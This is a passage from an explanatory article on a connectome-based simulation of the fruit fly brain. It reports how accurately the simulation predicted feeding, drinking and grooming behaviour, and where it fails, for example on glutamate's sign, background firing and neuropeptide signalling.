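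| Simulation predicted it wouldn't lift | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting that none would lift the rostrum would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent, so the overall accuracy understates the result. Of the 11 types that the simulation predicted would lift the rostrum, 10 did, whereas 11 types picked at random would be expected to include only one or two that did.

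The simulation also predicted that neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e would make MN9 fire less. This was surprising because these neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and scientists had suggested that they attract flies to it. When the team switched on these neurons in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend their feeding tubes towards weak sugar water. The simulation was also right that a strong bitter signal would stop the response to strong sugar, while a strong signal from the Ir94e neurons wouldn't.

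Next the team used the simulation to study how flies respond to water. It predicted that silencing each of six types of neuron would make flies less likely to drink, and that silencing each of another five would make no difference. The prediction was right for five of the first six types and four of the other five.

To check that the simulation worked for something besides feeding, Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 neurons that sense movement of the antennae. In real flies, these neurons make the fly groom its antennae. The simulation identified members of all four types of neuron already known to pass on the signal. One of these, aBN1, receives 103 synapses from one group of the sensory neurons and 78 from another. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, though the wiring diagram alone might suggest that both would. The team confirmed this result in real flies.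 Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the simulation allowed the second group to activate aBN1 as well, so inhibition may explain the difference, but nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

Of 164 predictions that the team could compare with experiments, 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the 106 types of neuron in the large test, most of which did nothing, 84 per cent of the remaining 58 predictions were correct, or about 49. The 164 seem to include comparisons with results that were already known, so they aren't all predictions in the strict sense.

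Shiu and colleagues could make the same change in the stand-in and in the original, which the Army Corps of Engineers could not do. They switched a neuron on or off in the simulation and in a living fly, and checked whether the effects matched. Matching effects are far better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high score on recordings, at least for the neurons they tested. They also learned much more from silencing neurons than Jonas and Kording did from breaking transistors, probably because they studied simple behaviours with known inputs and outputs rather than whole video games.

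### Where the fly simulation breaks down

The simulation's success depends on the wiring as well as the rules. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them under the correct wiring. Raising or lowering the strength of a synapse by 30 per cent, with some adjustment of the input, left the predictions at least 85 per cent accurate. Making inhibition 50 per cent stronger or weaker also had little effect on accuracy.

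The results depended much more on the team's assumption that glutamate, a chemical that about a quarter of the fly's neurons release, always inhibits other neurons. Earlier experiments suggested this, but glutamate can also excite neurons. When the team assumed instead that it excites them, bitter tastes and the Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9. In the large test, the simulation wrongly predicted that 16 per cent of the inactive types would lift the rostrum, up from 1 per cent. Nobody can yet tell from the wiring which glutamate synapses excite and which inhibit.

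Some of the wrong predictions probably came from the assumption that neurons are silent until stimulated. A type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its feeding tube, but it did nothing in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that helps to activate MN9. In a living fly, Scapula may fire constantly and suppress Roundup until Phantom silences Scapula. The simulated Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Researchers could give the neurons a low rate of background firing, but they would need to find out what that rate should be.

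The simulation also failed for a neuron type called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in real flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works partly by releasing neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the simulation leaves out. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neuron. The wrong prediction had led them to evidence of signaling that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Experiments on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suggest that such signals matter in other animals too, because the worm's wiring alone doesn't predict very well how activity spreads through its nervous system.

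Other researchers have used the simulation to study different behaviours. Sapkal and colleagues used it to stimulate the neurons involved in walking together with the sugar-sensing ones, which make a fly stop, and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking. Shiu and colleagues contrast their approach with training a network to do a task and then comparing its units with real neurons. They mention one such network of the fly's brain that had 734 adjustable numbers, while their simulation had one. Training can make up for missing biology by adjusting those numbers, but this also gives the network more ways to produce the right behaviour with the wrong mechanism.

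Newer wiring diagrams will allow researchers to simulate more complicated behaviour. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) maps the circuits that connect the bristles on a fly's head to its brain. These circuits help the fly groom the place where something touched it. Simulating only the brain may not be enough to explain this grooming, because as the fly sweeps a leg across its head, the leg bends other bristles, and their signals may affect what the fly does next. The simulation by Shiu and colleagues has no legs or bristles, so researchers would have to add a simulated body and test the simplifying assumptions that come with it.
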